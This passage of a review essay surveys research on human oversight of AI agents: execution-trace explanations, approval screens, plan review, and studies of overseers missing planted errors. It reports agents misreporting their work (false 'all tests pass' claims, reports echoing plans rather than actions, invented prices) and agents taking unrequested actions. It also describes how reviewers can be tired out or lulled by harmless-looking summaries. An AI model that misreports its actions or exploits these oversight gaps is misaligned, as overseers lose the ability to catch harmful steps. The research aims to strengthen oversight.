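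The prototype covers only the developers' and designers' levels. Yan and colleagues leave the users' level, which the company's manager would need, for future work. An explanation in terms of goals and intentions could trace the deletion to the goal of freeing space without mentioning bookkeeping. To say that a folder holds the accounts, a system needs knowledge of the business, which the agent's internal events may not contain.

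In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) write directly for users and work with agents based on language models. An execution trace is much like an action log. It records what the agent did and what came back, but can also include the agent's reflections. Their pipeline first splits the user's goal into requirements that it can check separately. At each step, a language model proposes whether the agent's next action treats a requirement as settled, and what evidence supports it. Each proposal must point to a place in the trace, and ordinary code discards those that don't.

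The code then compares the agent's behaviour with the evidence. If the agent acts as though a requirement is settled but the record contains no support for it, the code labels the requirement "ungrounded". If a tool has returned the answer but the agent carries on as if it hadn't, the code applies the label "missed external evidence". Finally, a language model writes a narrative using only the structured report.

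Vineis and colleagues ran the pipeline on 548 records of agents answering questions. For 32 of these records, human raters compared the pipeline's narratives with those from direct prompting, in which a model received the whole record and a request to explain it. The raters judged overall quality positively for 97 per cent of the pipeline's narratives and 31 per cent of those from direct prompting. They were satisfied with the coverage of 73 per cent of the narratives from direct prompting but judged 46 per cent of them unfaithful to the record.

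For 23 of the directly prompted narratives, human raters approved of the overall quality of 22 per cent, while an AI judge approved of 83 per cent. If a company used a second AI system to check its agents' reports, that system could also approve fluent but inaccurate ones.

Part of the pipeline's lead probably comes from comparing it with a weak baseline. Both methods used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's lighter models, and some records were too long for it to read at once. A stronger model might do much better with a plain request. The tasks also only involved answering questions, where an agent rarely has the chance to destroy anything.

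Vineis and colleagues state that detecting failures is not their main aim. In the server example, the manager's request would yield requirements such as "the disk has free space" and "the services still run". The agent could delete the accounts and still meet both requirements with good evidence, and the narrative would faithfully describe a success. The outcome might be different if the manager had added, "Delete nothing that lacks a second copy." An agent that deleted the accounts without checking for copies would then be treating a requirement as settled without evidence, which the "ungrounded" label is meant to flag.

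### Preferred detail and the wish to intervene

Some philosophers hold that an explanation gets better when it drops details that made no difference to the event, an idea close to proportionality. Bechlivanidis, Lagnado and colleagues (2017), in *Concreteness and abstraction in everyday explanation*, tested whether ordinary people agree. Participants rated competing explanations of everyday events and preferred concrete ones. The concrete explanations were short and added only a few details, so this preference is weak evidence about how people respond to a long series of instructions, such as three hundred commands. It therefore need not conflict with the Minecraft results, in which people disliked hearing about every block.

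Lim's (2018) dissertation at the University of California, Los Angeles, offers a way to reconcile such findings. Across five studies, people preferred simple explanations for simple events and complex explanations for complex ones. If overseers share this preference, it could mislead them about danger. Deleting a folder is a simple event, so the explanation "I deleted an old folder to free space" may seem complete.

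Readers may also forget the important detail after reading it. *Constructing causal stories* describes three experiments in which people built simplified mental models around the causes of an outcome and forgot or misremembered other details. Whether a second copy exists does not affect how much space a deletion frees, so a manager who remembers the episode as being about a full disk might forget that fact first.

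Research on self-driving cars shows most directly how a level of detail that people find comfortable can work against oversight. In *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024), passengers heard either vague explanations, which concealed the car's perception mistakes, or specific ones, which revealed mistakes such as taking a van for a bus. Specificity alone did not change how safe passengers felt, but they felt less safe and more anxious when specific explanations revealed many mistakes instead of a few. They also felt a stronger urge to take control than passengers who heard vague explanations. *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (2023) had already found a stronger urge to take over with specific explanations, even though the mistakes in that study had no consequences.

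A manufacturer that wanted calm passengers would choose the vague explanations, and its passengers would have less reason to intervene when the car was wrong. The specific explanations also carry a risk, because mistaking a van for a bus is usually harmless, and a passenger who grabs the wheel over it could cause an accident. We can't tell from how calm or anxious people feel whether they intervene at the right moments.

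Tests of comprehension have a similar gap because they cover only what an explanation contains. Suppose a company shows its managers the sentence "I deleted last year's backup folder to free disk space" and asks what the agent did and why. If the sentence omits that the folder was the only copy, every manager could answer both questions correctly, rate the sentence as clear and still mistakenly approve the deletion. To find that mistake, the researchers would have to know about the omission and record whether anyone refused to approve the deletion.

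## Experiments in which overseers must catch a bad step

Several research groups have shown people agents' work containing a known mistake and recorded whether they caught it. Some used mistakes an agent had made, while others planted errors themselves. Participants missed many errors of both kinds, whether they were reading summaries, full traces, single commands or finished code. The reason is less clear. The text may give them the wrong information, or they may face so many requests that they stop reading, and these two problems need different remedies.

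### Small errors in a full trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of Magentic-UI, the agent whose trace shows the plan, every action, summaries and screenshots. In the first, 12 employees of a large technology firm each used it to run three tasks at once. The tasks were to order a Hawaiian pizza, collect all the tuna appetisers from a recipe site, and calculate what a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The employees could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again, but the result was still wrong in one of nine completed pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium calculations.

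The most common error in the aquarium task was an invented number. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the price for a child, so it estimated one and added it to the total, where it looked just like a real price. Only three participants noticed, and none of them found the correct answer afterward.

The pizza error had a different cause. One participant added garlic puffs and fries to the order and read in the trace that the cart held three items. The participant believed this, but the cart held only two. A more detailed account from the same agent might have repeated the mistake, so the participant needed to look at the cart.

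Some people noticed a problem and carried on. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, remarked that this defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway. Several opened the details only when something in the final answer looked wrong. This habit is a problem for any drill-down display, which starts with an overview and lets the reader open the details, because a harmless-looking overview gives the reader no reason to open them.

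### Flowcharts, citations and assumptions

The second study compared three ways of summarising a trace. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether the agent's answers on finished tasks were right. The first format was a flowchart of the main actions in order. The second was a text that explained the answer, with phrases linked to screenshots. The third listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a family buying museum membership would bring no guests. The full trace was always available beside the summary.

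| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Average seconds on wrong answers | Right answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 427 | 92% |
| Cited text | 52% | 294 | 83% |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 542 | 100% |

The ranking of the formats is only suggestive. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. Each format also had its own three tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so the flowchart may have had harder tasks.

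Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A flowchart encourages this judgement because it divides the work into parts and shows their order. On the company's server, the agent measures the folders, picks the largest, deletes it and checks the free space. A competent engineer might do the same, so the sequence looks sound even if the folder holds the only copy of the accounts.

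A list of assumptions could include the line "Assumed that the backups exist elsewhere", which the manager needs to question. In the study, however, the researchers wrote the lists by hand. An agent would have to recognise that it had made an assumption before it could report one. The researchers also marked a requirement as met if the agent claimed in its trace to have met it, even when the claim was false.

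The list's advantage may come partly from the extra checking it prompted. People using it took longest on wrong answers, and they consulted the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the cited text. Some complained that the list showed the work out of context. A confusing format might improve accuracy simply because readers go back to the evidence, but a busy overseer may not accept the extra time this takes.

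### Faster checking and misplaced confidence

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the most successful parts into a new display, which put requirements and assumptions beneath the trace and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged eight answers, half of which were wrong, using this display for four and the ordinary trace for the other four.

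The researchers report the differences as Hedges' g, which expresses a gap between two averages in units of the usual spread of scores:

`g = correction × (average with new display − average with old display) ÷ standard deviation`

People who caught an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. Dividing the difference of −41 seconds by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the times vary around their average and is about 62 seconds, gives −0.67. The minus sign means people took less time with the new display. Small samples tend to exaggerate this result, so a correction shrinks it slightly to −0.65. The researchers treat 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

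| Measure | Ordinary trace | New display | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Seconds taken when catching an error | 271 | 230 | −0.65 |
| Confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

The effect on accuracy is too small and uncertain to count as an improvement, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.52 to 0.94. The averages in the paper imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the new display was no better for an overseer trying to stop bad actions. The whole gain of four percentage points came from right answers, two of which participants had wrongly rejected with the ordinary trace.

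The other two effects, on time and confidence, are larger but also uncertain. The interval for time includes zero, and the one for confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88. If the rise in confidence is real, it's a serious drawback, because a confident overseer is less likely to ask a colleague or look again before approving. The researchers suspect the rise came from the green tick marks shown beside requirements, including some the agent had not really met.

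The test may have understated the value of a better display. Participants could use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which would tend to narrow the differences between displays. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday life.

### One dangerous command

An overseer who approves actions one at a time sees much less text at once. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of this arrangement with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded the tester's response.

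Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. About 17 per cent refused when it came early in a session, compared with about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The company's automated check blocked far more of the same commands. Approval rates in ordinary use suggest that real users seldom refuse either.

The sample is large enough that the low refusal rate is unlikely to be due to chance. It is less certain how well the result applies to real work. The testers may have been careless because they had no code of their own to lose, but people who know they are being evaluated often take more care. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the outcome, since it published the result while making its automated check the default.

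The experiment shows that asking about individual commands can fail badly, but it doesn't show whether asking about a plan would work better. Every tester saw a request for a single action, and none was shown the same danger in a plan, such as "delete last year's backups and keep no copy". A plan might have led more people to refuse, fewer, or about as many.

The drop from 17 to 5 per cent fits the idea that repeated requests wear people down. But about 83 per cent of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Repetition within the session can't explain most of those failures, although some testers may already have been in the habit of approving requests in their daily work.

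### Defects in finished code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave overseers few decisions and plenty of detail. Thirty-six people who knew Python completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a defect that made the supplied tests fail and a comment pointing out the problem. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect but passed all the supplied tests. The instructions included a warning that those tests covered only basic functions.

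Participants could read and edit every line, run their own examples and question the agent. They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39 per cent). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 attempts, people did some checking beyond the compulsory tests, but much of it was too general to help, such as rerunning the example they had already seen or asking the agent to "check" its own work. In 40 attempts they examined a risk specific to the task, in 35 they produced evidence that exposed the defect, and in 30 they recognised what the evidence meant.

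One task shows why general checking failed. The agent had to total a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge with an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero, but testing a cancelled charge would not. Participants had the complete code, the most detailed description possible, but they still had to work out what to check.

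The share of silent defects that programmers fixed rose with their knowledge, from 17 per cent for beginners to 39 per cent for intermediate programmers and 57 per cent for advanced programmers, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The defects also varied greatly in difficulty, with success rates from 8 to 75 per cent, so the overall success rate is a poor guide to other defects.

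A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after an obvious one, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence that a single success can quickly restore trust.

### What an approval screen shows

To test whether the content of a request matters, researchers have to vary the content while keeping the number of requests the same. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) did this with 80 volunteers in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. Each volunteer made 12 decisions using one of four approval screens, and half the requests broke a rule the user had set.

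In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the tool is allowed and the file name looks ordinary. The problem is where the file's contents came from, which the request doesn't show. Two-thirds of the bad requests were cumulative in this way, with the problem arising from earlier steps. The others could be recognised from the action itself, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient.

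| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 |
| The user's rule and a full log in time order as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 |

Just above the buttons, the last screen showed the rule in the user's own words and the combined effect of the earlier steps and the pending one. For the invoices, the text read that "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and that the agent would send it to the auditor. The reader had to compare this effect with the rule, and could follow links to the events that supported the description.

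This experiment provides the most direct evidence so far that what people are shown affects whether they stop a bad action. Most of the improvement came from adding information. Participants approved only slightly fewer good requests, so they weren't just refusing everything. But the third screen added the user's rule and the history together, so the experiment can't show which helped. Seeing the rule may have been enough to remind people what to look for.

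The evidence for arranging the facts around the consequence is weaker. After adjusting for differences between tasks, Hossain and colleagues estimate that it reduced bad approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, overseers approved the same number of requests on each screen, 7 of 30. One sentence may be too short to explain how a file passed through several others.

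Only 20 users saw each screen, and bad requests were far more common than an overseer would normally see. The study also assumed the statement of consequences was correct. Hossain and colleagues want a further experiment with false or incomplete statements, since people may trust a confidently worded sentence more than a log they have to interpret.

### Approving plans and watching agents

An overseer can also intervene earlier, by changing the plan. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four oversight strategies with 48 people who supervised agents on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under strategies that involved a plan, but people's success at correcting such actions once they appeared did not improve as strongly.

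The two findings are consistent if reviewing a plan prevents some mistakes without making people better at spotting the rest. The research institute Data & Society (2026) describes a "goal-plan-execution gap", in which an agent can go wrong when it turns a goal into a plan and again when it carries out the plan. A manager who removes "delete old backups" from a plan corrects a planning mistake, but the agent can still make mistakes when it carries out the remaining steps.

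The strategies differed in what people read, how much they delegated and how closely they took part, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of plan-level detail. But interviews from the study suggest that people intervened when they could see that their judgement was needed, rather than whenever they had the option to.

Taking part in planning may also lead people to trust the result too much or too little. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite *Plan-Then-Execute*, a 2025 study by Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju, as evidence that involving users in an agent's plan does not produce appropriate trust. Trust is appropriate when an overseer accepts sound work and rejects faulty work.

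Watching the agent act has its own difficulties. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested agents and people on 16 kinds of "dark patterns", screen designs that manipulate users. One agent fell for a design that made consent to personalised advertising look necessary for a subscription, and ticked the box without asking the user. Even agents that recognised a manipulation often put finishing the task first.

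When people supervised the agent and could take control at any time, they avoided more of the manipulations. But supervision also narrowed their attention and increased their mental effort, and some manipulative designs still worked. Because the deception came from the website, an agent that believed the website could honestly report that it had "accepted the required terms", and its overseer would learn nothing about the trick.

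### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that better displays, the obvious remedy for missed errors, won't be enough, because supervising agents weakens the abilities that supervision needs. They draw on what Lisanne Bainbridge called the "irony of automation" in 1983. As a machine takes over more routine work, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is happening, and so is least prepared when the machine fails.

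They apply this to agents, arguing that users have to pursue their own goal while also checking the agent. The agent produces more text than anyone can read, and its steady requests encourage users to approve quickly out of habit. Over time, people who no longer do the work lose the skill to judge it.

The final step is a feedback loop, which could arise without any developer intending it. Developers may count approvals as a sign that an agent did well and use them in training. A tired overseer tends to approve confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, so training could produce more of both, which would weaken scrutiny further.

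Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines doesn't show they will adapt to agents, because search engines return results for a person to judge, whereas agents take actions that a person has to authorise while the work is still going on. They also argue that better displays won't solve the problem, because a display can't give a tired or unskilled reader the ability to use it. They want employers to schedule breaks, rotate reviewers, have people regularly do the work without AI, and plant errors to see whether reviewers are still paying attention.

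The experiments support parts of this argument. Anthropic's testers refused less often as requests accumulated, as would be expected if approval becomes habitual. Mitchell and colleagues identify two shortcuts in Dhanorkar and Passi's interviews with 17 experienced developers (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026). Developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, and they assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Some participants in *Looks Fine to Me* relied on passing tests in this way and missed silent defects as a result.

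These experiments did not test the claim about lasting loss of skill, because they covered single sessions, and a drop in attention over an hour is not a loss of expertise. Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between people's experience with AI agents and their success at fixing defects, though 36 participants are too few to rule one out. Their participants improved with practice and feedback, fixing 28 per cent of silent defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second. People can therefore get better at oversight, at least when someone tells them what they missed, which rarely happens in ordinary work.

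The feedback loop is also still a prediction. To test it, researchers would have to train some agents on approvals from tired overseers and others on approvals from rested overseers, then compare the agents' reports.

### Wrong level or too many requests

If overseers fail because descriptions are at the wrong level, they should miss dangers even when they are fresh and have few decisions to make, and better descriptions should help even if the number of requests stays the same. If overseers fail because they get too many requests, the same description should work early on and stop working later.

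Both predictions have some support. People missed silent defects in a session of only six tasks, and they missed about half the wrong answers in a session of eight. Among volunteers who each handled 12 requests, bad approvals were less than half as common with the most informative screen as with the least informative. These results suggest that content matters. The fall in refusals over a long session suggests that the number of requests also matters, since the testers saw the same kind of request throughout.

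*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) partly tests the effect of the number of approval requests. In it, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group was asked to approve every action. Another saw only the 10 that an AI reviewer passed on, including all seven unrequested ones. A third wrote standing rules in advance and received about 11 requests on average.

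Showing people fewer requests did not lead them to refuse more often. People who saw all 18 requests approved 40 per cent of the unrequested actions, while those who saw 10 approved 46 per cent, even though both groups read the same descriptions. The group with standing rules approved 67 per cent of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Most of their rules told the agent to ask, so they still had to decide.

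This is evidence against the idea that any cut in the number of requests will restore attention. It is weaker evidence about fatigue in long sessions, because even 18 requests is far fewer than 50. The three groups also differed in other ways. People who have written their own rules may feel that they have already dealt with the risk, and having an AI reviewer may have affected the second group. An unrequested action also isn't always unwelcome. Nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, and some may have welcomed the lounge pass.

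The two explanations also affect each other. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, overseers took a median of 33 seconds per decision with the most informative screen, twice as long as with the short description. At that pace, a hundred requests would take about 55 minutes instead of 27. A company that made every request more informative without sending fewer could therefore tire its overseers sooner. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which models a human reviewer who gets tired, concludes that sending too many actions for review can make a system less safe.

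Replacing many small requests with one plan changes both the level of abstraction and the number of requests, so it can't show which one caused a difference in results. Separating the two causes would require varying the wording and the number of requests independently, which none of these experiments did.

An attacker could exploit either weakness. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind anticipate attacks that tire reviewers with requests and attacks that give them harmless-looking summaries. Limiting the number of requests would help against the first kind of attack but not the second.

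## Records of how agents report and how people review in practice

Records of ordinary work can show what agents tell people, and how people respond, when nobody is testing them, whereas experiments with planted errors show what overseers miss under conditions researchers chose. Most such records come from software development, where some developers let a tool save everything their agent does. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) gathered these records from public code repositories. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared what the agents planned, did and reported in an early release of the collection, which had 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls.

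### Measuring a report against the log

A report is prose and a log is a list of commands, so the researchers first had to put both into the same terms. They sorted every logged action into one of six types: reading, writing, executing commands, using the network, organising the work, and everything else. A language model split the agent's plans into steps and its report into claims, and word cues then assigned each step and claim to a type. The last message of the session counted as the report. Each session became three sequences, P for the plan, L for the log and R for the report, which the researchers compared with these formulas:

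`omission = 1 − (logged actions that a claim refers to ÷ all logged actions)`

`divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) ÷ |P|`

`drift towards the plan = LCS(R, P) ÷ |R| − LCS(R, L) ÷ |R|`

LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of steps that appears in both sequences in the same order, even if other steps come in between. |P| and |R| are the numbers of steps in the plan and the report. Divergence is zero when the agent carried out every planned step in the planned order. Drift, which the researchers call "repair", is positive when the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the log.

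They also measured recoverability. A language model read only the report and listed the types of action it implied, and the researchers scored this list against the log:

`F1 = 2 × matching entries ÷ (entries in the list + entries in the log)`

An invented session on the company's server shows how the measures behave:

| Text | Content | Types |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Read the clean-up settings, edit them, run the clean-up script | read, write, execute |
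| Log | Read the settings, measure the folders, list the backup folder, delete it, measure the free space | read, read, read, execute, read |
| Report | "I edited the clean-up settings and ran the clean-up." | write, execute |

Suppose the matching step links "ran the clean-up" to the deletion. The report then refers to one of the five actions, so omission is 0.8. The log contains two of the three planned steps in order, so divergence is 0.33. Both of the report's steps appear in the plan but only one appears in the log, so drift is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A reader who lists one write and one execute gets one entry right, so F1 is 2 ÷ 7, or 0.29.

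If the agent had instead written "I deleted last year's backup folder, the only copy of the accounts", omission would still be 0.8, because the report would still mention only one action in five. The measure counts actions without weighting them by importance, so a report that mentions the loss of the accounts gets the same score as one that leaves it out.

### Four claims about 59 actions

Across 5,115 sessions, reports referred to an average of about 9 per cent of the logged actions (an omission score of 0.906). The model that read only the reports reconstructed the log with an average F1 of 0.20 and a median of 0.14.

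These figures mostly reflect how short the reports were relative to the sessions. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Since the researchers matched each claim to at most one action, a report with four claims about 59 actions can't have an omission below 1 − 4/59, or 0.93. The observed median was 0.95. A reader who correctly inferred one action from each of the four claims would get an F1 of only 8 ÷ 63, or 0.13. A report that referred to all 59 actions would amount to a second log, in which a reader could easily miss the action that mattered.

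Two features of the method make reports look less complete than they are. An agent that writes "I renamed the function in all twenty files" has reported twenty edits but is credited with one. The researchers also compared the last message with every action in the session, although a session usually contains several requests and the agent normally answers each. SWE-chat now has almost 18,000 sessions and more than 229,000 user prompts, about 13 per session, so the agent may have reported many of the missing actions in earlier messages.

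Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't measure whether the omitted actions were risky, which is the most important gap for an overseer. They searched the logs for commands that are hard to undo, such as recursive deletions, and found 1,148 of them, or 0.3 per cent of all actions, but they don't give a separate omission figure for these commands. Because the commands are so rare, the overall omission figure could be 0.91 whether the reports mentioned all of them or none.

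About 63 per cent of the claims were about something the agent had done, 32 per cent were about an outcome, such as "all tests pass", and only 5 per cent were about something the agent had not done. In the server example, "I did not look for another copy" would belong to this last group.

After adjusting for the length of the session and the report, omission from reports was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where developers later changed or removed the agent's code. Brief reports are therefore normal for these agents, and a reader can't treat brevity as a warning that the work went badly.

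### Reports that resemble the plan

Agents often departed from their plans. In the 2,646 sessions with both a recognisable plan and a log, average divergence was 0.36. An agent learns what a task requires as it works, so a departure from the plan is not necessarily a mistake. Developers were no more likely to change an agent's code afterwards when the agent had departed further from its plan (odds ratio 1.00, range 0.74 to 1.35).

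The more agents departed from their plans, the more their reports resembled those plans, with a rank correlation of 0.55 across 2,327 sessions. When agents had followed their plans exactly, the reports were typically closer to the log. In the sessions with the greatest divergence, the typical report was closer to the plan than to what the agent had done.

Part of this correlation is built into the formulas. If the log contains the whole plan in order, anything the report shares with the plan it also shares with the log, so drift can't be positive. Positive drift therefore requires some divergence. The researchers found nearly the same relationship after controlling for the lengths of the three sequences, but that doesn't remove the built-in link. The formulas don't force drift to become positive at high divergence, so some of the pattern probably reflects how agents write. With only about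 four claims per report, though, the index is coarse, and it can't distinguish an agent that is trying to look obedient from one that bases its summary on an old task list.

If the pattern is real, it undermines a common way of checking agents. Five of the 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed relied heavily on the plan when they reviewed finished work. One said, "I just look at the plan", and didn't care what the agent did in between. If an agent departed from its plan but its report echoed the plan, this developer would be falsely reassured.

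It also matters which plan the developer looked at. In 535 sessions, the agent both wrote a structured task list and described its plans in prose. The steps in the two overlapped with an average F1 of 0.275. Agents write the two at different levels of detail, so this low overlap doesn't mean that the plans contradicted each other. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich combined the two, and acknowledge that using either alone would have changed their divergence figures.

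A vague plan is also easier to stick to. If an agent plans only to "run some commands", its divergence is zero in any session where it runs one. The formula can miss departures from a precise plan too, because it compares actions only by which of six types they belong to. If an agent plans to compress log files but then deletes the accounts, its divergence is zero because both actions count as executing a command. To find out whether an agent did what the overseer approved, researchers would need to compare the actions' targets and consequences as well as their types.

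### A lenient model judge

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had also hoped to measure how many claims in the reports were unsupported. Simple rules could check claims that named a file or command, and a language model judged most of the others. To test the model, they had a person judge 99 of the same claims against the log without seeing the model's answers. The model accepted 66 of the claims, the person accepted 36, and the two agreed on 55.

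Some agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect:

`kappa = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) = (0.556 − 0.455) ÷ (1 − 0.455) = 0.185`

This is far too low to rely on. The errors also ran mostly in one direction, since the model accepted 37 claims that the person rejected and rejected only 7 that the person accepted. The researchers therefore draw no conclusion from the model's estimate that 35 per cent of claims were unsupported. Vineis and colleagues found that an AI judge was similarly lenient towards explanations written from agents' logs. Before a company uses an AI system to check its agents' reports, it should therefore compare that system's judgements with those of people.

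The omission figure still holds despite this failure, even though the model supplied some of the matches. With only four claims and 59 actions, even a perfect judge could hardly have changed the result. Plan-step extraction passed a separate check, with an F1 of 0.81 against the researchers' preset threshold of 0.75.

The claims that the person rejected show what the measures miss. One agent reported "All tests pass", but its log showed only searches through test files. Another said it had pushed its changes to a remote server, but its log ended with a command that checks the state of the local files. Both agents may have believed what they wrote. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that displays should link each claimed outcome to the action that verified it and mark claims that have none. For "the disk problem is fixed", the display would link to the measurement of free space. This would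 help the manager confirm that the disk had room but wouldn't reveal that the accounts were gone.

### False reports that users noticed

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 coding sessions, including 5,785 from SWE-chat, for problems that led a developer to correct the agent or push back. They found 16,118 such episodes. In 38 per cent, the agent had broken an explicit instruction, and in 23 per cent it had misreported its own work, for example by falsely claiming success. Episodes became less frequent over time, but these two problems made up a growing share of them.

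The 23 per cent is a share of the problems developers noticed, so it isn't an estimate of how many reports are false. A developer who believed a false report had no reason to object, so the search could not find those cases. The growing share of misreporting is hard to interpret for the same reason. Agents may have improved at coding faster than at reporting, or developers may have become more suspicious of reports.

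Online complaints have the same blind spot, but they cover a wider range of users. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) found 6,623 descriptions of failures in 163,487 Reddit posts. About 10 per cent of these descriptions concerned agents that misreported their actions, and about 12 per cent concerned agents that departed from the expected or agreed course. One user said an agent had reported updating 15 files when it had left one unchanged. Another complained that an agent "quietly" did something else after the user had approved a plan.

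Mittal and colleagues then asked 73 experienced users to rate kinds of failure for severity and ease of noticing. Kinds rated more severe tended to be rated harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between severity and ease of noticing. Failures rated both severe and hard to notice included misreported actions and consequential actions that agents took without asking. These ratings are opinions, and only 14 to 17 people rated each kind of failure, but they suggest that counts of noticed failures may be least complete for the most severe ones.

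The same study shows that interviewers who ask only "what has gone wrong?" will hear about a misleading sample of failures. When Mittal and colleagues asked participants to recall an agent's failure without any prompt, only 36 of the 73 described a specific one, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 kinds. After reading short scenarios, at least one participant recognised each kind from experience. How often people recalled a kind of failure unprompted was also unrelated to how often they recognised it.

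### Rejected plans and approved commands

The clearest evidence that people respond differently to broad and narrow requests comes from Anthropic, whose users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval and only 3 per cent of requests for single actions. At first sight, this suggests that overseers should approve plans. However, a rejection rate combines how often people see something they don't want with how often they notice it. If people reject only what they object to, then:

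`rejection rate = share they would object to if they understood it × share of those they catch`

Users can't catch more objectionable plans than there are, so on this assumption at least 39 per cent of plans contained something the user disliked. The 3 per cent for single actions could mean that users find 3 requests in 100 objectionable and catch them all, or that they find 30 objectionable and catch a tenth of them. Usage data can't distinguish these cases because they give only the share of requests that are objectionable multiplied by the share of those that users catch. The experiment with 1,053 testers could isolate inattention because the researchers chose a command that everyone should have refused.

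People may approve most requests because most single actions are harmless. Anthropic acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, though it also argues that such a high approval rate suggests people approve by reflex. Even a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly all requests to list a folder or run a test.

Plans also give users more to object to, because each covers many choices. Suppose a user would reject 3 per cent of single actions, and a plan describes 16 independent actions clearly enough for the user to judge each one. The chance that the user objects to at least one is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or 39 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, since real actions are not independent and Anthropic doesn't give the number of steps in a plan. But a gap as large as the one Anthropic found could arise even if users paid equal attention to plans and single actions.

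People may well read plans more carefully too. The developers in Dhanorkar and Passi's study put effort into plans because changing a design early is easier than changing code later. They asked agents, for example, why a plan needed two classes, and sent plans back for more detail. Some of Anthropic's 39 per cent may be this kind of drafting. Rejecting a plan because of its folder layout shows that a developer has read it carefully, but not that they would notice a dangerous deletion.

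Finally, different users see different kinds of request. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of users have at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. The 3 per cent rejection rate therefore covers only the requests that users still receive. If users have exempted routine commands, the remaining requests should be riskier than average. If careless users have turned the checks off altogether, those still answering should be more careful than average. Both effects would raise the rejection rate, so careless approval could be more common than the figure suggests.

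Baumann and colleagues found the same ambiguity in finished code. When agents wrote almost all the committed code in a session, users kept 65 per cent of the agents' lines, compared with 56 per cent when people and agents wrote the code together. The researchers caution that the higher figure may reflect better output or less scrutiny. An automated scan also found about 3.2 times as many new security flaws per line in code that agents wrote almost alone. The tasks may have differed, but the result is a good reason not to treat acceptance as a sign of quality.

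To separate the effects of attention and content, researchers would have to show some users an action within a plan and show others the same action as a single request. Usage records can't separate these effects because users and agents decide when a plan is worth making.

### Skimming, spot checks and trust

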